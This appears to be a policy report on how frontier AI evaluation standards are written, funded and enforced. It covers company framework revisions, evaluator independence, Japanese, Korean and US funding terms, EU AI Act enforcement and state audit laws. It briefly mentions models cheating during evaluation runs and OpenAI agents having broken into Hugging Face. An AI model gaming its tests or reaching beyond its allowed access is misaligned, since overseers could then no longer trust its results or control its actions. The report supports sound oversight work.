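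and under the lenient measure, which counts only the first group, it is 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Companies were also less likely to announce that they had loosened a commitment than that they had tightened one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one revision, Google DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling in speed ("2x") from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation in the next version. It did not mention this change in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

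About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to about 48% of all material changes. Neither figure is a good measure of whether the frameworks got safer overall, since one important threshold can matter more than many procedural commitments.

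Zhu acknowledges a weakness in his method. He used Claude models from Anthropic, whose own framework is among those studied, for the first round of coding and the later checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on which changes the companies had announced was below the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. But their silent rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with his 58%, so the broad finding holds. The strict rate drops to 49% if Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

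The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. Zhu wants the law to require a list of each change and its direction.

If a grant agreement requires a developer to test models according to the developer's own published framework, the developer can later change that condition by revising the framework. The funder can prevent this by naming the framework's version and date in the agreement.

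### OpenAI's guidance for evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a stronger case for letting companies write first drafts. The company published it in May and hopes it will inform national and international standards. Like the government institutes, OpenAI asks evaluators to choose the harness based on what they want to claim, and it adds that a test of safeguards needs the strongest realistic attack.

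Much of the advice draws on important details that a general committee might miss. For example, raising the computing budget in one set of the UK institute's hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. The model was still improving at the highest budget, so OpenAI argues for treating such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also wants reports to give the expected cost of each success. A model that solves a task once in 20 tries at $50 a try costs $1,000 per success, which might be cheap for a criminal even though a 5% score looks reassuring.

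OpenAI's interests show in its recommendations on harnesses. It asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to include at least one run in Codex, its own coding tool, which makes sense because customers use the models there. But it also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Although rivals can inspect Codex's open code, OpenAI presumably trains its models to work well in it and Anthropic presumably doesn't. A standard that named Codex as the common harness could therefore favour OpenAI, even if nobody intended that. A standards committee should probably prefer the alternative OpenAI also offers, a fixed set of harnesses.

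None of this makes the guidance unreliable. Its list of what a report should disclose closely resembles what the government institutes recommended two months later, and no item on it obviously helps OpenAI. A committee could adopt the whole list without prescribing a harness.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Developers can also affect a standard through the people who apply it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Hiring an outside evaluator helps only if the evaluator can give a bad grade without serious consequences for itself.

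Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects the work to continue for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, writing it costs the evaluator $2 million in expected revenue. Even an honest evaluator might then give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result, such as a run in which the model may have cheated.

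In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic at the level of an employee. This is a concession in Lerner and Tirole's sense, and it came when the industry needed one, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

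- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after only a time-limited review for secrets.
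- Developers should not retaliate, and funding should continue after an unflattering report.
- Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

These conditions would rule out some arrangements that developers have proposed or used. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models, but then one developer would be evaluating another. OpenAI's legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol would also be hard to reconcile with the third condition, whether or not OpenAI used it.

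Several of the signatories run evaluation organisations, which would get more work if every developer had to admit several evaluators. Like the developers, they are writing a standard for their own trade. Their conditions still seem reasonable, and readers can allow for this interest more easily because the signatories published the text under their own names.

The Forum's conditions cover who evaluates and on what terms, but not how deep an evaluation must go. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", from level one, an audit of a system over a limited period, to level four, continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would stop a developer from using "audited" for both four days of testing and a year of full access. A funder could also ask for a specific level, such as a level-two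 audit of each new model.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI developers not pay their assessors directly. It cites the energy company Enron as a warning, because Enron's auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and missed its fraud. Under the plan, leading developers would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, so a company that spends $20 billion would pay $10 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who could work with the same company only for a set period.

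Under this plan, an evaluator that wrote a harsh report would still get its next job, because the developer would no longer hire it. The fund would also have to decide which evaluation methods to accept, which would make it a kind of standards body. But the companies would have to agree to pay, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, so developers might still have some say over the rules at the start. A government could reduce that risk by providing the initial money itself, on condition that the assessors publish their methods. It would then get draft methods from people who don't sell models, although each developer could still refuse to give them access.

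## Which public money reaches frontier AI, and on what terms

A government that wants better evaluation methods could create a fund for independent assessors or add a condition to money it already spends. Several governments pay domestic companies to build large AI models, give researchers time on public supercomputers, or buy AI services for their own staff. They usually ask for something in return, such as protection against leaks or a share of the results. Few ask for anything related to evaluation, and those that do mostly ask it of organisations that don't build frontier models.

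### Japan's national model

Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that METI announced ¥387.3 billion (about $2.5 billion at ¥155 to the dollar) in June 2026 for a model that will underpin AI for robots. The money goes to Noetra, a company that SoftBank and other Japanese firms founded. Noetra is working with the state research institute AIST, and they plan to release a first model as early as this fiscal year and a better one each year after. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* puts the possible total at ¥1 trillion.

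NEDO's call for proposals, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), requires applicants to set measurable performance goals, guard against technology leaks and explain how they will handle the main risks. Its examples of risks are problems with technology, data and computing power, which threaten the project rather than the public. Neither the requirements for applicants nor the selection criteria include a safety evaluation or a contribution to a standard.

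NEDO mentions international standards once, in a rule that lets a foreign company or university join if the project needs its help to win an international standard. NEDO doesn't ask anyone to do standards work.

The same call sets much stricter conditions on carbon emissions. Under one route, a company sets an emissions target for 2030, has an independent body verify its emissions under a named guideline, and publishes the results every year. If it misses the target, it must buy credits or explain publicly why. Small companies and those with low past emissions, presumably including Noetra, can make a lighter commitment. This is an adoption condition in a contract for an AI model, and a safety condition could use almost the same wording to require a named document and an outside verifier.

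According to NEDO's basic plan for the project, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, outside experts test the model's performance every year and help decide whether the project continues. NEDO also reviews the performance measures annually, with a board that METI organises, to keep them in line with globally established ones. NEDO could probably add a measure of safety at one of these reviews without rewriting the project.

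### Smaller grants to Japanese developers

GENIAC, an older Japanese programme, spreads less money over more developers. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) offers about ¥10 billion in total, covering half of a large company's eligible costs and two-thirds of a smaller one's.

Recipients have to share some of what they learn, for example in a blog post or a talk, but they don't have to publish their data, code or models. They report annually on commercial progress for five years after the project, and may have to return part of the grant if they make a profit. The call doesn't require them to evaluate safety or work on standards.

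The strictest duties concern secrecy. A company must limit which employees can see its core technology, pay them well enough that they are less likely to leave, and get confidentiality agreements from partners. A company that refuses to fix precautions NEDO finds inadequate can lose its grant. If companies also had a duty to share test methods, these rules would need an exception for it. Otherwise, a cautious company would share as little as possible.

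GENIAC projects normally last six months, which is too short to get a document through SC 42 but long enough to run an evaluation and publish the results in a common format. NEDO could encourage this through its selection process, which already gives applicants extra points for promising pay rises, holding certain government certificates on employment practices, and trying out the model with customers. Adding points for an independent safety test would cost nothing, but it would partly reward companies that had planned one anyway.

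### Korea's competition

Korea supports its developers mainly with computing power and data. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) names the five original teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The government picked SK Telecom and Naver Cloud as chip suppliers and planned to lend chips to the other three teams. It also planned to spend about 30 billion won on shared datasets and broadcast video. The selected companies would also get an official "K-AI" label.

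When the ministry later looked for another team, it offered the equivalent of 768 Nvidia B200 chips, The Asia Business Daily reported. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that is worth about $20 million a year. A Korean start-up would struggle to find that much support elsewhere, though it would hardly matter to OpenAI.

The teams have to pass government evaluations to keep this support. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes the first round. One part, worth ten points, was a set of benchmarks from the National Information Society Agency covering mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. If the five subjects counted equally, safety was worth two points. Another part, worth 20 points, used 13 widely recognised tests. A team could therefore easily make up for a poor safety result with points from elsewhere in the evaluation.

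The ministry enforces its criteria. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in a round decided by the originality of the models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver is one of Korea's largest internet companies, so the ministry was evidently willing to upset an important recipient. In September, however, The Korea Times (2026) reported that a Naver Cloud consortium had beaten SK Telecom to another state project. The penalty for failing one programme is softer when a company can still hope to win the next.

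Naver's new project is a model specialised in cybersecurity. A model that finds weaknesses in Korean networks so that engineers can fix them could presumably also help an attacker find them, so a test for dangerous abilities would be especially useful here.

The Korean government has also obtained data that evaluators can use. Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) describes 29 datasets, including red-teaming data, that the five original teams built with a public budget of 15 billion won and that the government opened to others in August. This works like an output condition, except that the output is data instead of a draft standard. Because developers can train on the same data, it will be more useful for improving safeguards than for testing them.

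### Money for people who write tests

Public money comes closest to carrying a condition on standards when it goes to evaluators. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *研究開発とSociety 5.0との橋渡しプログラム 令和６年度補正予算 研究開発等計画* sends money through METI and NEDO to companies and other researchers, who can pass some of it to universities. Its aims include developing core technology for evaluating AI safety and working vigorously towards ISO and IEC standards. The second aim resembles a duty to take part in standards work, but it binds recipients only if NEDO writes it into their contracts.

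A NEDO project with a similar background released guidelines and evaluation protocols in May 2026. Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) describes them as basic procedures that help businesses identify the risks of AI-powered systems. They may become useful standards for products, but they fall short of testing whether a frontier model can attack a network.

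Another Japanese project is building a shared safety benchmark. 関根 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, explains that developers and researchers started it in autumn 2025 because a company that judges its own model may lack the means or the honesty to do it well. About 60 people attended the first meeting. A language-model centre at the National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year, and Japan's AI Safety Institute has now taken over the project. Here, a modest public budget got people to collaborate on a test without imposing a legal duty on anyone.

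Governments can also offer prizes, which pay only for success. JJA's *生成 AI の利活用促進「GENIAC-PRIZE」開始について* (2025) relays a METI notice of about ¥800 million in prizes for work on several themes, including finding and reducing the safety risks of generative AI. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) proposed that the UK provide £10 million of seed grants, free public computing, and £50 million in prizes and milestone payments for technology that makes AI safer or easier to check. One suggested prize, of £10 million, was for ways to let an outside auditor confirm facts about a model without seeing private data, which would help with the conflict between testing and trade secrets. But prizes work best when the judges can recognise a solution, and for many frontier risks, there is no agreement on what a good evaluation looks like.

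Prizes also don't suit slow committee work. ETRI, a government-funded Korean research institute, led the work on Part 2 of SC 42's testing series and says it took more than five years. Few companies would keep an engineer on such a project for a prize they might never win, but a public institute can because its salaries don't depend on next year's sales.

The UK's evaluation institute also funds outside research, and in 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of work on evaluating general-purpose models. Buying a test method is simpler than attaching a condition to a research grant, because the contractor has no separate research project that would take priority. But the funder still has to persuade developers to use the method.

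### Public computers

Public supercomputers give governments a way to enforce evaluation requirements without having to recover money already paid. The UK's AI Research Resource gives researchers access to large machines, Canada has promised about C$2 billion for domestic AI computing, and the EU plans to support "gigafactories", very large sites for training models. An operator could require anyone who trains a model above a certain size to run a specified evaluation before taking the finished model off the system. A user who refused would lose the next allocation. The US research network NSFNET enforced the use of TCP/IP in much the same way.

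The rule would mostly affect universities and start-ups. Leading developers own or rent far larger computers, so any that disliked the evaluation would train elsewhere. The rule could still provide experience with a shared test, because dozens of small teams would use the same method and complain about its faults.

### Purchasing as a lever

Governments deal more directly with leading developers as customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. $200 million is about one day's sales at Anthropic's estimated revenue for the third quarter of 2026. But a government contract can matter beyond its dollar value, because it reassures other customers and brings classified work that a developer can't get elsewhere.

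The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, oversees more than $116 billion in federal contracts. In March 2026 it made an agreement with CAISI, the American evaluation centre, to improve testing on USAi, a platform where agencies try out and buy AI tools. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods to test models' performance, security and functions in federal employees' real work. The two agencies will also write guidelines for other agencies to use before and after they adopt a tool.

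The agreement puts no stated duty on developers, but it might still influence them, because a company that knows how a large customer will test its model has good reason to run the same test first. Federal buyers, however, care most about whether a model works for them and keeps their data safe, and it takes a different test to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

Another proposal from the same month would apply much more widely. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, GSA drafted a clause on safeguarding AI systems for all contracts in which the supplier sells AI to the government or uses it to do the work. The clause would cover a consultancy that uses a chatbot to draft a federal report. If such a clause required models to have passed a shared evaluation, thousands of contractors would start asking their AI suppliers for the result. That would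 be a stronger incentive than a grant, but a demanding test could leave agencies with very few suppliers.

Federal purchasing rules already set conditions on how models behave. GSA (2026) updated its internal AI policy in March to match three White House memoranda. One of them, M-26-04, directs agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and to ask sellers for documents such as model cards, which often include test results. This begins a reporting duty for leading developers, but it doesn't require them to follow an international format. The White House could also use purchasing rules to set requirements for safety reports.

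CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI show that developers will accept some duties without a grant. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and Edwards reports no payment to the companies. CAISI is also working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Korea is preparing criteria for buying AI, which the OECD says will cover performance, reliability, transparency and risk management.

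### The terms side by side

| Programme | Amount | Recipient | Duty on evaluation or standards | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's national model | ¥387.3 billion, possibly rising to ¥1 trillion | Noetra and AIST | Annual performance tests | None on safety evaluation or standards |
| GENIAC 2026 | About ¥10 billion | Developers in Japan | None | None |
| GENIAC-PRIZE | About ¥800 million | Prize winners | One theme on safety risks | Payment for results |
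| Japan's safety evaluation research | Part of a supplementary budget | Companies, universities and institutes | Aim of contributing to ISO and IEC standards | Nearest to participation |
| Korea's foundation models | 768 B200 chips or equivalent for the added team, plus data | Korean consortia | Government tests that include safety | Nearest to adoption, of a national test |
| Korea's training data | 15 billion won | The five original teams | Datasets for public use, including red-teaming data | Output, of data |
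| CAISI and GSA agreement | No payment to developers | Federal agencies | Evaluation methods and guidelines | None on developers |
| CAISI testing agreements | No reported payment | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access for government testers | Voluntary access |

None of these programmes is known to require a leading developer to help write or adopt an international evaluation standard. The search covered NEDO's calls and project plan, published accounts of the Japanese and Korean programmes, and American announcements about GSA and CAISI. It did not cover the detailed terms of EU, British and Canadian schemes or of US defence contracts, any of which could contain such a clause. Noetra's special contract terms could also add duties that the call does not list.

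### Who can be moved

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is nearly $2 billion a day. METI's ¥387.3 billion equals about 30 hours of that spending, and the whole GENIAC budget equals about 47 minutes.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ministries. Much of the $725 billion pays for cloud services unrelated to frontier models, while a grant for standards work only has to cover that work. A few engineers and some computing time might cost $10 million, which a government can easily afford. The amounts matter more when a standard could delay a model's release.

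The developers' own money could also pay for far more evaluation than most public programmes do. Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% levy would raise about $360 million a year, more than five times GENIAC's budget, if it applied to all $725 billion of spending. The actual amount would be lower because only part of that spending is on general-purpose AI.

Public money has the most influence over organisations that can't easily replace it. Noetra would probably not exist in its present form without METI, and GENIAC covers at least half of its recipients' eligible costs. Universities and evaluators need funding for salaries and computing time, and suppliers that want federal contracts have to accept the government's terms. The largest developers can turn down both funding and contracts, so for money alone they will probably help only with things that take little effort, such as definitions and reporting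 forms.

### Power, land and secure computers

One could argue that governments have more influence than this because developers don't need grants but do need things governments control. A data centre needs land, permits and a connection to the power grid. Some work also needs secure facilities or staff with security clearances. If these are scarce, a government can offer a developer something very valuable at little cost to taxpayers.

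Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI for capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month. If capacity like that is worth 10% more to a developer than it costs, getting it one month sooner is worth $310 million, and a permit that brought it forward by six months would be worth nearly $1.9 billion. A developer might well accept a strict evaluation standard in return for such a permit.

I think this is the best reason to expect public support to influence the largest firms, and CAISI's agreements are consistent with it, since companies gave access without any reported payment. But it has practical problems. The company that needs the permit may not be the one that trains the model. In Anthropic's deal, a condition on the site would bind SpaceXAI, which would have to pass it on to Anthropic by contract. The government also loses most of its leverage once the power is on, unless the permit needs renewing.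 And because regions compete for data centres, a developer can avoid one region's evaluation requirement by building in a neighbouring region that doesn't have one.

Conditions may work better when attached to secure computing, which is harder for developers to get elsewhere. A government that offers a developer a classified facility could ask for standard records of every test run there, with the sensitive questions removed. The developer would agree only if it valued the facility enough to accept the paperwork.

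### A condition for a national model

Japan's project is a good place to design a condition because its rules are public and most of the necessary machinery exists. Suppose NEDO added three duties to Noetra's contract:

- Before each annual release, Noetra gives the finished model, and a version without safeguards, to Japan's AI Safety Institute and an independent evaluator for at least 20 working days.
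- Noetra publishes a report that follows the July 2026 edition of the international network's best-practice document. It states the harness, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating, and gives results from two harnesses.
- By March 2028, when the first contract period ends, Noetra and the evaluator deliver a complete draft test method to the network and to Japan's delegation in SC 42.

Suppose this work costs ¥1 billion a year, and NEDO withholds ¥2 billion a year, about 0.5% of the first year's award, until Noetra delivers. Noetra would then lose more by skipping the work than it would save, even if NEDO never recovered money it had already paid. Because the project pays for commissioned research, the ¥2 billion might have to be a separate fee.

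The access duty should work well here. In its call, NEDO envisages owning the intellectual property in the main development work, so it should be able to insist on a test version. The timing also suits the project, because twenty working days is a small part of an annual cycle and Noetra has no established business that would lose sales in the meantime.

NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* says the project will release the model's weights within Japan. Testing before release is particularly important in this case because users who have the weights can often remove the safeguards, and nobody can reliably recall every copy if a tester finds a problem later.

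The first difficulty concerns the report. If NEDO paid only for good safety scores, Noetra would benefit from weak elicitation, so the fee should depend on doing the test properly. But then Noetra would be paid the same even if the result were frightening, and METI, which has spent hundreds of billions of yen and wants Japanese companies to use the model, would decide what happens next. NEDO could at least promise to publish the evaluator's findings before release and explain in writing why it was going ahead. This would copy the carbon rule, which lets a company that misses its target explain why.

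Secrecy could also cause delays. Japan's export controls can require a permit before a company shares controlled technology with a foreign organisation, and the most experienced evaluators are mostly abroad. The call's exception for foreign partners who help to win an international standard might let a foreign evaluator join, provided NEDO settles the security terms before the 20 days begin.

The draft method might also be rather untested, because Noetra's first models will probably be weaker than the best American ones. If a model can't find a flaw to exploit in the test environment, the test won't show whether the scoring rules handle cheating. The evaluator should therefore run the same method on the strongest model anyone can download. British and American testers have already done something similar with Kimi K3.

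Noetra's project ends in March 2031, possibly before an international standard is approved. If SC 42 took six months to register a project after receiving the draft in March 2028, the 36-month limit would run until September 2031, and the people who wrote the method might have moved to other work before the final vote. NEDO could pay one expert to stay with the committee for another year, which would cost very little compared with the rest of the budget.

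Even if all this went well, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no duty to use the method. They might adopt it if it were better than their own, or if Japanese ministries refused to buy models that hadn't been tested with it. If neither happened, Japan would have a well-documented test that its own national model had passed, and foreign developers would keep choosing their own tests unless a law required otherwise.

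## How law gives evaluation standards force

A law can reach developers that don't need public money. Lawmakers who regulate technology often state the result they want and leave the details to a standard. The standard is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, while one that doesn't has to prove that its own method is good enough. Most companies therefore prefer to use the standard. The EU has long regulated toys and machinery this way, and its AI Act applies the same approach to frontier models.

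### The duty to evaluate in Europe

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents.

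*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also attack their own models to look for systemic risks, and document these tests.

The word "standardised" is difficult because, as Paskov, Berglund and colleagues pointed out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), no standards existed for the evaluations the Act required. They proposed that such standards should protect four qualities: a result should be true of the test itself, it should carry over to real use, other people should be able to reproduce it, and other organisations should be able to run the test on their own computers.

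METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol falls short on the first of these because the estimate depends so heavily on how METR scores cheating. The government institutes have published guidance since Paskov and colleagues wrote, but it is voluntary and does not settle how cheating should be scored. A developer could probably defend an estimate of either 11 hours or 71 hours as the state of the art.

### The harmonised standard and the Code

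A harmonised standard would give companies a clearer way to comply with EU law. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the EU Ombudsman. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write the standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats them as compliant, but only with the duties that the standard covers.

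If a harmonised standard called for scoring cheating as failure and reporting how many runs it affected, a developer that followed it for Sol would report 11.3 hours and the number of affected runs. If the Commission thought the figure was too low, it would have to show why following the standard wasn't enough. Without the standard, the developer would have to defend its choice of scoring rule.

No such standard exists yet, so the EU is using the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the interim. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the final Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with Article 55. Developers who follow the Code's safety chapter write a risk framework, test their models with state-of-the-art methods and, in most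 cases, bring in outside evaluators.

The Code gives developers weaker protection than a harmonised standard would. The recitals to the 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, confirm that developers may rely on a code that the authorities have found adequate, but codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amendments also end the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act, since its legal effect is limited anyway.

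*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under Article 55 but must persuade the Commission that its own approach meets them.

### The request that hasn't come

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* shows that the Act tells the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", and that general-purpose models are among the things those standards should cover. The request that the European Commission did send names Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. Those are the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 55 isn't among them.

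The omission is deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. As of December 2026, there is no public report of a standards request for these models.

The 2030 date is plausible. The delayed high-risk standards are due about 43 months after the Commission asked for them. If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the standard would arrive in August 2030.

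A good argument for waiting is that the Code lets several developers try out the same commitments, and a committee could later start from whatever works. But the developers have less reason to settle on one method while each can argue that its own is adequate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

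The Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

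Such an evaluation could go deeper than most outsiders' tests. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation under which the Commission could appoint independent experts and demand access to a model's source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. METR has to negotiate for access, but the Commission could fine a developer that refused.

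Staffing is the obvious weakness. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus recitals call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but they don't provide funding for this.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. These are sensible questions, and the companies can answer them without an agreed test.

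### American state laws and the auditor's problem

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A developer could meet that requirement by explaining that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and tests for biological risk by its own method. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for choosing a poor standard.

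In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) defends letting companies design and disclose their own practices while government bodies check the claims, as a way to gather evidence while the science is young. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California government, but the report does recommend that the state strengthen its weak system of outside evaluation.

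California added two laws in 2026 whose original drafts dealt mainly with who evaluates AI. The original SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Each certifier would have proposed its own way of judging risk, so a developer could have looked for the most lenient certifier that the courts and the public would still believe. The original AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited.

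Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) describes the audits as independent verification of developers' key disclosures. He sees the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, though they share a set of duties rather than a test.

An Illinois auditor will therefore have to choose what to audit against. The developer's own framework is the easiest choice, because the auditor can compare the company's promises with its records. But Stelling and colleagues found that those promises are often so vague that almost any behaviour would pass.

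The auditor could use ISO/IEC 42001 instead, but that would leave the quality of the tests mostly unexamined. The institutes' best-practice document would help more with assessing test quality, since an auditor could check whether the developer kept its tuning data separate from its final questions. But it doesn't yet cover agents or attacks on safeguards, so the auditor would need another method to assess much of the catastrophic risk.

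A federal document might have filled the gap, but it is not public, so state auditors can't apply it. Lehane wrote in July that the Trump administration was preparing testing standards, timelines and processes for evaluating the most capable models' cyber abilities. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the resulting voluntary framework and that smaller labs were unhappy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still called for its release, so that Congress could draw on it when writing a law.

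### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the deal as "police yourselves".

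The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, under which companies will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer with modest controls that work could get a clean report. The wording also doesn't require the evaluator to measure the model's capabilities.

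Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices", and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, the obvious starting point will be whatever the companies have agreed by then.

### The trade rule

International trade law gives governments another reason to care who writes a standard. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rule on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly finished. It can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. A rule that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to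 trade, although another country can try to prove otherwise.

In 2002, Peru won a World Trade Organization case against the EU over an international food standard. The EU allowed companies to sell only one species of fish as sardines, while the standard also let sellers use names such as "Pacific sardines" for others. The EU argued that only standards adopted by consensus should count, but the Appellate Body disagreed.

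Suppose SC 42 finishes ISO/IEC 42119-8, its specification for testing generative AI, without setting a minimum number of prompts, and Korea then requires a different test with at least 3,000. An exporting country could complain that Korea should have based its test on the international document. Korea could reply that a tester can follow that document and still try too few prompts to find a rare fault. That reply is strong, but Korea has good reason to try to avoid the dispute by arguing for a stricter text while SC 42 is still drafting.

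In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. By that reasoning, guidance from the ten-member evaluation network probably doesn't qualify as an international standard, and neither would rules that three American developers wrote for themselves. Standards from SC 42 are much more likely to qualify. If the network wants its methods to count in trade law, it needs to send them through a committee such as SC 42, where China also votes.

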